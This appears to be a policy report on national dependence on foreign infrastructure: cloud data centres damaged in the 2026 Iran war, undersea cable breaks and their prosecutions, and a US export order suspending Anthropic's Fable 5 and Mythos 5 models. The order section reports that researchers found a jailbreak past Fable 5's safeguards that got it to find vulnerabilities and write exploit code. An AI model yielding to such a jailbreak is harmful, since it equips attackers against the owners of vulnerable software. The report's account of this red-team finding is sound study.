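The war on Iran that began in February 2026 led to the first large case of damage to the computers themselves. In March, Iranian drone strikes damaged two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and a facility in Bahrain, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reports that customers had to move their work to other regions.

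Some of them could not move everything. AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centres with separate power and network connections. Data copied to two zones should survive the loss of either. In September, about six months after the strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore anything hosted only in one of the three zones in the Emirates. It also said that damage across several zones in Bahrain had effectively taken the whole region offline (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, calls the loss of customer data permanent.

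A customer in the Emirates with a copy in a second zone still had its data, but a customer in Bahrain could have kept such a copy and still needed another in a different region. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* makes the same point about the limits of zones. Stark and Wilkie had warned about the habit of planning for the loss of one site but not of a region. A bank whose regulator required its records to stay in Bahrain could not legally have kept a copy abroad.

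The model is the easier part of an AI service to replace, because its developer can run another copy elsewhere, while the customer's own material may exist nowhere else. For a hospital, this material could include a version of the model trained further on its records, the documents the model searches before it answers, and the instructions that connect it to the hospital's other systems. If the hospital stored all of this in one place and lost it, it would have to rebuild the service even after regaining access to the developer's model.

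The strikes also weaken one argument for hosting AI at home. A data centre inside the country is safe from cable faults but exposed to every other danger the country faces. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) describes the damage as a test of the region's plans to spend billions on becoming an AI hub.

The Gulf's cables were still under threat in October. Ynet's *Iran plans to cut Gulf internet cables and block repairs* (2026) says that Iranian officials told Reuters they could attack the cables, and stop ships from repairing them, if the United States and Israel renewed their attacks. Outages could then last months. EconoTimes' *Iran Guard Cites Hormuz Cables* (2026) reports that an industry group counted five active cable segments across the Strait of Hormuz in May, and puts the route's share of the world's international bandwidth below 1%.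 That share doesn't measure the risk to Kuwait, Bahrain or Qatar, because any undersea cable from those countries to the open ocean has to pass through the strait. Their exposure depends on how much traffic they can move to land routes across Saudi Arabia.

### Services at home that stopped with the cable

Some of the services that failed were ones people thought of as local. A cash machine in Tonga's capital gives Tongan money to a Tongan customer, but the bank needed a link to staff in Fiji to recover. Similarly, two people in the same West African city could be unable to pay each other if the bank's app, its sign-in system or the company that approved the transaction ran on computers in Europe. A payment fails if any step crosses the broken cable.

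A place can lose its connection even when its cable is undamaged, because the equipment also needs power and people to maintain it. In 2000 a volcanic eruption forced the evacuation of the Japanese island of Miyake-jima. Its cable was undamaged, and emergency generators kept the equipment running for a time after the island's power failed, but nobody could stay to maintain them. Clare and colleagues add that surrounding islands also lost their connections, because their microwave links ran through Miyake-jima's cable. Two cables laid there later can draw power from their other ends.

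AI embedded in ordinary software can create the same hidden dependency. If a hospital stores its appointment records on site but uses a model hosted abroad to assign patients to clinics, a cable outage would stop bookings even though the records were safe. Disconnecting the international link for an hour on a quiet Sunday would probably reveal the problem, but checking where the data is stored would not.

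### What should hold for AI, and what may not

The findings about cables should apply almost unchanged to foreign AI. Routers handle a request to a language model like any other traffic, so the request would have failed in Tonga, been slow in Matsu and taken a longer route around the Red Sea. The wait for a repair ship and the shortage of spare cable don't depend on what the cable carries.

The Matsu outage also shows the danger of congestion. A text message is much smaller than the roughly 7,600 bytes that Koneva and colleagues measured for a question to a model and its answer. If text messages took 15 minutes, an ordinary user's requests to a model would have been at least as slow, and most software would have timed out long before then. A service with priority could have worked. But Matsu's priority list named institutions on the islands, and listing a hospital does not automatically cover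 traffic to a foreign model that its software vendor rents under the vendor's own name. A government preparing such a list for AI would have to ask vendors about this traffic.

How much harm follows is much less certain, because people in these cases had barely begun to depend on AI. Tonga's outage came ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Matsu's began about two months after it. The medical team in Tonga knew how to examine patients and keep notes without a model, so it was at the lowest degree of dependence or below it. A clinic that had handed its triage or its records to a foreign model would lose more than its daily report to the ministry. On the other hand, staff could now fall back on a language model running on a laptop, an option they didn't have in 2022. We cannot tell from the old outages which of these changes has the larger effect.

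Matsu's successful backup would also be hard to scale up. Vietnam would need about 17,000 Gbit/s, or several thousand microwave links, to give its 100 million people the 170 kbit/s each that proved too little in Matsu. Taiwan could also support the islands from its main island, where the banks, ministries and telecoms engineers were unaffected. A whole country cut off from foreign AI would have no unaffected region to draw on, and would have to decide in advance which services should get the little capacity that remains.

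## Investigations: accident or sabotage

Most cable faults are accidents, so a single break is weak evidence of an attack. The cause still matters for planning because a government can estimate the risk of accidents from past faults, whereas an attacker chooses the moment and may target several cables at once. In the cases below, investigators usually identified the ship quickly but rarely proved why its anchor was on the seabed.

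### From a lost signal to a motive

A cable's owner knows to the second when the signal failed and roughly where. Investigators compare this with the identity, position and speed that ships broadcast to avoid collisions. Usually only a few ships were near the cable at that moment, and any ship dragging its anchor would have slowed down. The anchor also leaves a furrow in the seabed that a survey vessel can follow.

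These traces identify the ship, but police need to board it to establish the motive. The *Eagle S*, a Russia-linked oil tanker, damaged five cables in the Gulf of Finland on Christmas Day 2024, and Finnish police seized it. *Judgment of the District Court of Helsinki in the Eagle S case* (2025) lists evidence that includes data from the ship's voyage recorder, transcripts of radio calls, WhatsApp messages, the captain's standing orders, an expert inspection of the anchor gear and a weather report. A worn-out brake supports the claim that the anchor fell by itself. The recorder and the radio transcripts help show what the officers noticed afterwards and what they told the authorities.

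Even with full access to the ship, investigators may not be able to tell whether a government was involved. They would have to prove that the ship broke the cable, that the crew knew, and that somebody ordered it. An order would leave traces in payments or private messages, probably in another country. Intelligence services may have such evidence but not want to reveal it in open court.

Investigators lose most of the evidence when a suspect ship sails away. In January 2025 Taiwan suspected the cargo ship *Shunxing 39* of damaging a cable, but rough seas kept officers from boarding, and it went on to South Korea. In November 2024 the Chinese bulk carrier *Yi Peng 3* passed over two Baltic cables as they failed. China let Swedish accident investigators visit the ship but kept the Swedish prosecutor off it. In April 2025 the investigators concluded that they could not tell whether the crew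 had released the anchor on purpose.

### What the courts decided

| Date | Ship and flag | Damage | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | *Newnew Polar Bear*, Hong Kong | Gas pipeline and telecoms cables, Baltic | Hong Kong dropped the main charge in November 2026; small fines |
| November 2024 | *Yi Peng 3*, China | Two telecoms cables, Baltic | Swedish accident investigators could not settle the question of intent |
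| December 2024 | *Eagle S*, Cook Islands | One power cable and four telecoms cables, Baltic | Finnish court dismissed the case in 2025; appeals court revived it in August 2026 |
| January 2025 | *Vezhen*, Malta | One telecoms cable, Baltic | Swedish prosecutors ruled out sabotage |
| February 2025 | *Hong Tai 58*, Togo | One telecoms cable, Taiwan | Captain sentenced to three years |
| December 2025 | *Fitburg*, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | Two telecoms cables, Baltic | Captain and boatswain sentenced to prison; captain to appeal |

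According to the indictment, the *Eagle S* had a worn brake on its anchor winch, a corroded pin in its chain stopper, and a securing cable attached to the wrong part. The district court accepted that the anchor fell because this gear failed. Prosecutors accused the officers of ignoring obvious signs that the anchor was down. They never alleged that the officers set out to cut cables or followed anyone's orders.

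The timing counts against the officers. The anchor hit the power cable at 12:26. At 3:20 the Finnish authorities asked about the anchors, and two officers replied that both were up and secure. The ship sailed on and damaged four telecoms cables between 6:04 and 6:44. One officer said in his defence that he had answered in good faith, because nobody had lowered an anchor since departure.

In the *Fitburg* case, the anchor left marks for 130 kilometres from the edge of Russian waters, according to The Maritime Executive's *Finland Jails Captain and Boatswain for “Intentional” Anchor Dragging* (2026). The court found that the anchor's locking mechanism had worked, which makes a failure like the one on the *Eagle S* harder to believe. The ship dragged the anchor for about two more hours after the Finnish authorities ordered the crew to raise it.

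Reuters' *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member for Baltic Sea Cable* (2026) reports that the court sentenced the captain to three and a half years in prison and the boatswain to two years and ten months, and ordered them to pay about €1.9 million in damages. Both denied wrongdoing. The boatswain argued that he had no authority to lower the anchor on his own, according to The Maritime Executive's *Captain and Boatswain Go on Trial in Finland for Anchor Dragging Incident*.

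The verdict uses "intentional" in a narrow sense. The court held that the captain and the boatswain must have known the anchor was down and sailed on anyway. Prosecutors did not claim that the captain had ordered it down or that the boatswain had lowered it. Reuters calls the offence aggravated sabotage and The Maritime Executive calls it aggravated vandalism. Both are probably translating the Finnish offence that the *Eagle S* judgment calls aggravated criminal mischief. It covers damage that seriously endangers energy supply, health care, defence or a similar function. A conviction does not require evidence that a foreign government was involved, and the Finnish judges did not rule on whether Russia was behind the *Fitburg*.

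The *Newnew Polar Bear* case ended with almost no punishment. *A Tale of Two Undersea Cables Sabotages* (Mok, 2026) describes how Hong Kong prosecutors dropped the criminal damage charge in November 2026 after failing to locate key witnesses. The captain was fined about $500 for breaking navigation rules and the shipping company about $200, while the damage exceeded $50 million. The captain's lawyers called the damage an accident and said the company had told him to sail without a replacement anchor to keep an icebreaker schedule. The same voyage also damaged a Russian cable to Kaliningrad, which would be odd if Russia had planned the operation.

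The *Hong Tai 58*, a ship with a Chinese crew, was close to Taiwan's shore when its anchor broke a cable to the Penghu islands. The coast guard detained the ship the same day. In June 2025 a court in Tainan sentenced the captain to three years in prison, Taiwan's first such conviction. Prosecutors did not charge the seven other crew members, for lack of evidence. Because Taiwan caught the ship in its waters, it avoided the two main obstacles in the Baltic cases, which were getting access to the crew and establishing jurisdiction. The verdict did not show that Beijing had ordered anything. Taiwan does not treat every Chinese ship that breaks a cable as hostile, and its prosecutors declined to charge the captain of the barge that damaged the Dongyin cable in 2026.

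### The Red Sea

The Red Sea cable cuts of February 2024 were probably an accidental result of a deliberate attack. Yemen's Houthi movement hit the cargo ship *Rubymar* with a missile on 18 February. The crew dropped anchor and abandoned ship, and the vessel drifted for days before it sank. American officials blamed its anchor for the cuts. The Houthis denied targeting cables, although Yemen's internationally recognised government had warned that they might. The anchor explanation is consistent with the ship's drift, but the wreck lay in a war zone and no independent investigator published an examination of the broken cables.

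Nobody has established who was responsible for the September 2025 cable cuts near Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. The ICPC considered a passing commercial ship's anchor the likely cause. Suspicion fell on the Houthis because they had attacked ships before, but a motive and past attacks don't prove responsibility without evidence such as a ship's track or a damaged anchor.

### The Russian exercise near Svalbard

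In April 2026 the British defence secretary, John Healey, disclosed an operation against three Russian submarines. His *Defence Secretary No9 speech* (2026) identified them as one attack submarine and two specialised vessels from GUGI, the Russian defence ministry's deep-sea research directorate. British and allied forces tracked them for more than a month until they left. Healey released pictures of GUGI's base and vessels and said the vessels are built to survey undersea infrastructure in peacetime and sabotage it in a conflict.

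In a September Reuters report, published by MarineLink as *NATO Allies Disrupt Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Exercise* (2026), two unnamed Western officials said that the submarines had been near Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic, practising with a secret technology for disabling cables without leaving evidence. Two cables of about 1,400 kilometres link Svalbard to the mainland and carry data from the world's largest satellite ground station. The officials said that Britain, Norway and the United States had stopped the exercise, and that British and Norwegian officials had shown their findings to Moscow, hoping to make it hesitate.

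The public evidence is strongest for the submarines' presence. Healey and Norway's defence minister both spoke on the record, and Britain repeated its account to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, where Russia has a seat. Nobody has published evidence of the weapon, and the officials who described it would not explain how it works. Healey did not mention the weapon, Svalbard or the United States in his speech, so his account does not confirm the most alarming part of theirs. He placed the activity in the Atlantic north of Britain and in "wider UK waters", though an operation of more than a month could have covered both those waters and Svalbard.

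All accounts agree that Russia damaged no cable. Reuters' officials described a rehearsal for a war with NATO, which is different from a plan to cut cables in peacetime. It is unclear how much the allies prevented. Healey said the Russian operation had failed, whereas *UK admits Russian submarines operated over subsea cables for a month* (Thomas, 2026) presents the disclosure as a sign of Britain's limits, because Britain had no submarine available to challenge the Russian ones.

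Ship tracks near Svalbard are harder to interpret. Humpert (2026), in *Russian trawlers cross Svalbard cable route*, reports that Russian fishing vessels repeatedly crossed the cables. Trawlers go back and forth over the same ground when they fish, so the repeated crossings could be ordinary fishing. One of the two cables failed in January 2022. Norwegian police concluded that human activity had probably caused the damage, but closed the case without charging anyone.

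### Two readings of the same record

Those who think deliberate cable cuts are increasing point to the run of Baltic incidents, Russia's specialised submarines and the *Fitburg* verdict. The data company Windward, cited by MarineLink, counted at least 11 damaged Baltic cables between October 2023 and the end of 2025. It also recorded 13,079 ships drifting over or near infrastructure in the North Sea in 2025, up 52% in a year. Security experts see this drifting as mapping before sabotage. On this view, a dragged anchor is ideal cover because any break can pass for bad seamanship.

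Other officials have moved toward the opposite view. Martin (2026), in *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*, reports that governments around the North and Baltic seas are increasingly confident that the incidents were accidents and that the Kremlin did not direct them. A good alternative explanation is the "shadow fleet" of up to 1,000 ageing ships with obscure owners that Russia uses to export oil while avoiding sanctions. A larger number of badly maintained ships in a shallow sea would drop more anchors by accident.

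The steady number of faults worldwide rules out a large wave of sabotage but not a small campaign, because five or ten deliberate cuts a year would not stand out among the usual 150 to 200 faults.

The number of cables damaged in the Baltic is not obviously abnormal either. Eleven in 27 months is about five a year. If anchors cause 30% of the world's cable faults, or 45 to 60 a year, the Baltic's share is around a tenth. By a common estimate, the Baltic carries up to 15% of the world's seaborne cargo. One ship can also damage several cables. The *Eagle S* alone broke five, and the five ships in the Baltic rows of the table account for about a dozen. Five events are too few to show a trend, and a proper comparison would need the region's fault history from before 2023, which cable owners keep confidential.

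The drifting figures are weak evidence of sabotage. A ship may drift while it waits for a berth or orders, and Windward's own count of drifting ships in the Baltic, where the suspicious breaks happened, fell by 5% to 526.

Those who attribute the cable damage to accidents must now explain the *Fitburg* case, unless an appeals court overturns the verdict. Two men knowingly dragged an anchor across a busy cable route for hours, and prosecutors believed they were trying to damage more cables when Finland stopped them, according to The Maritime Executive's *Finland Prosecutes Captain and Bosun in Anchor Dragging Incident*. Recklessness or fear of admitting a mistake could also explain their conduct. No investigation can count against the sabotage explanation if its supporters treat a lack of proof as a sign of a skilful attacker.

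False alarms also do harm. They make a hostile government look more capable than it is, without its having to risk a ship. They can lead governments to spend on patrols when spare cable and faster permits would shorten every outage. They may also tempt governments to hide cable routes, although fishing crews need accurate charts to avoid the cables. Mistaken suspicion harms sailors too. The *Eagle S* officers spent months under a travel ban before the district court dismissed the case, though the appeals court has since found that they have a case to answer.

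The most defensible position is that most cable breaks are accidents, that at least one recent crew was far worse than careless, and that Russia is preparing to attack cables in a war. Governments can plan for simultaneous breaks without waiting for a court to decide whether the last one was deliberate.

### Does reliance on AI make cables a better target?

The strategic argument is that the more work a country sends to AI models abroad, the more stops when its cables fail. As that reliance grows, an attacker can do more damage each year with the same cut. A cut also hits many sectors at once. If staff have lost the skills to work without AI, the harm lasts longer than it did in Tonga or Matsu.

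The argument applies best to an attacker that does not control the victim's models. The United States could order an end to a country's access to American models without cutting a cable. Russia cannot, so cutting a cable is one of the few ways it could interrupt that access. China is in the same position towards countries that use American models. If the victim relies on Chinese models, though, China could simply refuse access, and cutting a cable would separate its own companies from their customers.

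Attackers also depend on cables. China's exporters and banks need the cables that cross the seas around Taiwan, and damage near a crowded route can hit the wrong owner's cable, as the broken Russian cable in 2023 showed. A government already at war may accept such losses, so this risk is a better safeguard in peacetime than in wartime.

The ability to reroute traffic weakens the argument further. After the *Eagle S* broke four telecoms cables in a day, the telecoms company Elisa lost three international connections, but its security chief testified that the effect on customers was negligible. A representative of Cinia, which operates the cable between Finland and Germany, told the court that several simultaneous failures could have stopped internet services whose servers were outside Finland. An AI model that a hospital runs on foreign servers would be one such service. Finland has several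 other routes, including some over land, and the four cuts did not come close to causing such an outage, but an island with only two cables would be far more vulnerable.

The attacker also cannot predict the effect. Governments themselves do not know which of their services depend on foreign models, so an outsider would have to guess. A defender with a satellite link could keep priority text requests going. An unpredictable threat is of limited use to a state that wants to force a concession, though unpredictability matters much less to one that only wants to cause confusion.

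Cables were valuable targets before AI because they carry payments, military messages and nearly all other international data. Dependence on AI makes them more valuable mainly where no staff remain who could do the work without it, so a working local fallback would remove much of the extra incentive to attack. There is no public evidence that anyone has targeted a cable because it carried AI traffic.

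### Who may prosecute

A coastal state can enforce its criminal law in its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from shore. Its exclusive economic zone extends from there up to 200 nautical miles from shore. In that zone, the state controls fishing and seabed resources but has little power over passing ships. Most of the Baltic breaks happened in such zones.

Two articles of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea decide most cases. Article 97 covers collisions and other "incidents of navigation" and allows only the ship's flag state or the accused sailor's own country to prosecute. The rule reversed a 1927 international judgment that let Turkey try a French officer over a collision at sea, and it protects sailors from arrest by other countries whose interests they damage. Article 113 requires each state to punish its own ships and people for breaking cables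 deliberately or through culpable negligence, but it does not require a flag state to investigate well or impose a meaningful penalty.

In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court read Article 97 literally. It ruled that the anchor's fall and the officers' alleged negligence were part of operating the ship, so this was an incident of navigation and Finland could not try the officers. The judges thought the rule would apply even to an intentional crime. Henrik Ringbom, a professor of maritime law, warned that ships with an indifferent flag state could now break cables without consequences.

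The Helsinki Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in August 2026. As Martin explains, it held that the alleged crimes took place in Finland because their effects were felt there. It accepted that the first fall of the anchor could have been an accident, but not the continued voyage after the officers had wrongly assured the authorities that both anchors were up. That reasoning closes part of the gap, but it would still protect a crew that does not know its anchor is down, or one that stops at the first call. The decision was open to a further appeal, and the three officers have left Finland, so a new trial may not reach them. The owners of the power cable want about €105 million from the three men, which individual sailors are unlikely to be able to pay.

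Mok thinks the flag-state rule is why a court in Hong Kong, thousands of kilometres away, handled the *Newnew Polar Bear* case, and that affected countries should handle such cases themselves. The *Fitburg* convictions show that they can, if they stop the ship in time and their courts accept jurisdiction. But if every coastal state asserted the same power, rival states could use a cable fault as a pretext to seize ships.

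### Patrols, licences and repair money

NATO began its Baltic Sentry patrols in January 2025, alongside Nordic Warden, a British-led effort to monitor undersea infrastructure. The eleven months between the *Vezhen* and *Fitburg* incidents are weak evidence that the patrols prevented damage, because thirteen months passed without a comparable case between the *Newnew Polar Bear* and the *Yi Peng 3*, before any of these patrols existed. The patrols' clearer benefit is speed. Finland stopped the *Eagle S* before it reached more cables, and it seized the *Fitburg* on the day of the damage.

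Britain has since promised another £100 million for its submarine-hunting aircraft and launched Atlantic Bastion, a programme that combines warships with uncrewed systems. Such forces may deter a navy, but they do less to prevent accidents, such as those caused by a cargo ship's rusty anchor chain. Port inspections and prompt radio calls are cheaper ways to prevent them.

In August 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses undersea cables that land in the United States, adopted a presumption against licences for companies controlled by "foreign adversaries", a category that includes China and Russia. It also required operators to have security plans, and restricted equipment from suppliers it considers a threat. These rules reduce the risk of spying or interference by a cable's owner or supplier, but they don't prevent damage from ships' anchors.

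The European Commission's 2025 action plan on cable security covers prevention, detection, repair and deterrence. In February 2026 the Commission recommended security measures and announced €347 million for cable projects, including €20 million to strengthen repair capacity. Stronger repair capacity would shorten an outage whether the cause was an attack, a storm or a careless crew.

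## Case reports: access refused by a government or a company

In June 2026 the United States used export controls to block access to a commercial AI model for the first time. The order took effect within hours, and the government lifted it 18 days later.

### From 9 June to 1 July

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was open to anyone and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so the company gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, found a jailbreak, or a way past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code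 showing how to exploit one.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, estimates that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. By midnight the company had disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

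G7 leaders met in Evian, France, the following week. On 16 June they discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" abroad use the American models, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said the next day that he expected progress within weeks. Meanwhile, more than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions.

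Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again on 26 June, exempting a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that every organisation on the list was American, so the G7 discussion had not yet helped anyone abroad.

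Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 took much longer to reach foreign users.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved American organisations |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved American organisations |
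| By 10 September | The public, worldwide | Also the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA |

The European Union had negotiated ENISA's access in early June, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The agency had access by 10 September, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026). An order that formally lasted 18 days therefore seems to have delayed one foreign public body's access by about three months.

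### Why Americans lost access too

The order depended on nationality, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. American export law treats anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as foreign. Anthropic could not serve a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Seattle, but it could serve an American colleague using the same internet address.

Many requests also reach a model through software that hides the person making them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that a company's duty to comply could extend to internal tools and autonomous agents that call a controlled model. A hospital's software may use one account key for hundreds of doctors, and the provider sees only the key. Anthropic had an hour and a half to act and faced penalties for every mistake, so it could comply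 safely only by switching the models off for everyone.

The exemptions of 26 June avoided this problem by naming organisations and covering their foreign staff, so nobody had to check individuals' nationality. This approach could make a future order easier to apply, because a provider that can serve a list of approved organisations can also refuse a list of foreign ones, and the effect on its American customers might be small.

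Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout, so customers could switch software that called Fable 5 to an older model. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and few organisations can have reorganised their work around it in that time. The June order is therefore weak evidence about the harm from losing a model that a hospital has used for two years, or from losing all of a developer's models at once.

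### The legal device

The Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter instead of writing a new regulation. In such a letter, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without public notice or comment. BIS had used such letters in 2025 to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

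Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A section of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The firm found no precedent for using these powers against all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose.

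They also question whether using a model is an export at all. When somebody abroad sends a request, the weights stay on the provider's servers and only an answer comes back. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that House members thought BIS lacked that power.

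The government's best response may be that access to a model leaks the technology inside it through distillation, in which a rival asks the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters this argument by comparing the model to ordinary software. The rules restrict showing foreigners a program's source code, which people can read, but not its object code, which computers run. An expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules don't treat object code as a release of the source. By the same logic, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make every answer an export.

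Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks the government could plausibly control particular outputs, such as working code for a cyberattack, because export law covers information needed to develop restricted items. To justify blocking harmless requests as well, it would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate them from harmful ones.

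Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later. Doubts about an order's legality give foreign users little protection, because a provider facing criminal penalties obeys within hours and a court case takes much longer.

### What the two sides dispute

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the administration then imposed the export control reluctantly, as a last resort.

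Anthropic considered the finding minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. It later tested other models, and all of them, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

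Neither account is independent, since Anthropic chose and ran those tests and Sacks was defending his former colleagues. In the company's favour, it reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and accepted that it would refuse more harmless coding requests. It may have done this either to fix a serious flaw or to end a damaging dispute over a trivial one.

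The motive is also contested. The Defense Department had already stopped using Anthropic's products, and the government had tried to label the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). This means that no other department had to examine the evidence before the models became unavailable, though it doesn't prove that the order was political.

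### Earlier refusals

Foreign customers had lost digital services for legal or political reasons before. Three cases differ in who made the decision and how much warning the customer had.

In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against officials of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions named the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft acknowledged that Khan had been disconnected but denied that it had ever stopped serving the court. The dispute is partly about whether Microsoft or the court disconnected him, since a customer that fears losing its whole contract may disconnect one person itself. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk,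 an open-source package developed in Germany.

Nayara Energy is an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's state oil company Rosneft owns about 49%. The European Union sanctioned it on 18 July 2025, and days later Microsoft suspended its services. Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned the company. Nayara said it could not reach its own data despite holding paid licences, and went to the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services at the end of July, after about eight days. Microsoft, an American company, had applied European sanctions to an Indian customer, so a buyer has to consider the laws of every place where its supplier does business, as well as those of the supplier's home country.

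In June 2024, OpenAI gave developers in China about two weeks' notice that it would block their API traffic from 9 July. It had never officially offered the service there, so it was enforcing its existing terms. Chinese competitors, including Alibaba and the company now called Z.ai, quickly offered free usage and help with switching. In 2026, Z.ai similarly released a new open-weight model the day after the US government's order against Anthropic.

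As far as the public record shows, none of these refusals closed an essential service for long. Email and office software are easy to replace, and Chinese developers had local models to turn to. The cases are better evidence of how refusals happen than of their effects. Companies act quickly when they risk sanctions, sometimes go further than the law clearly requires, and may reverse the decision after a customer or government objects.

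### How a hub becomes leverage

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained this kind of power in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. New users of an international network tend to join the hub that already has the most connections, so over time a few hubs carry most of the traffic. A state with authority over a hub can gather information from its traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also deny others access to the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

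Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system lets banks send each other payment instructions. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's data to trace terrorist finance. In 2012, under American pressure, the European Union made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. The banks still had money but had lost the normal means of moving it abroad.

Hosted AI allows both effects. Requests pass through the provider's computers, and Anthropic required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate jailbreaks. A government that can compel the provider might demand those records. It can also order the provider to refuse requests, as the US government did in June.

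A chokepoint gives a state leverage only if its targets have few substitutes, the state has legal control over the chokepoint, and the state can tolerate the harm that closing it would do to its own interests. Farrell and Newman focus on the shape of the network and on legal and institutional control. The third condition is familiar from research on sanctions, which often fail because they hurt the country that imposes them.

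### Does AI meet the conditions?

Whether a country has a substitute depends on the task. Many models can turn a consultation into a clinical note, and some can run inside the country. Few models can do the most advanced cybersecurity work. Woodward and Rogoyski report a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, the large Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026. On a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary foreign customer would see a smaller gap.

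The United States meets the condition of legal control in practice, though a court might eventually reject the theory behind the June letter. Its control also extends beyond formal orders. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners after a government request. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers.

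The June order was hard to sustain because it took the models away from American customers and, under its original terms, locked out Anthropic's foreign engineers. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American laboratories at up to 70%. Rozenshtein warned that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole industry.

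An order to cut off Tonga would barely affect a provider's revenue, while an order to cut off Germany or Japan would reduce it substantially. This condition therefore protects large markets better than small ones, and the smallest countries are also the least able to build an alternative.

### China's control over its own models

Graylin and Rosenwasser explain that every public AI service in China must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. More than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025. The regulator can fine, suspend or blacklist a provider, and the state holds special shares in leading AI companies. In 2020 China also required licences to export certain recommendation algorithms, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok.

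Beijing has also accepted disadvantages for its own AI industry. After Washington approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, Chinese officials discouraged domestic laboratories from buying it, although it outperformed the local chips available to them. The officials wanted to create demand for Chinese semiconductors.

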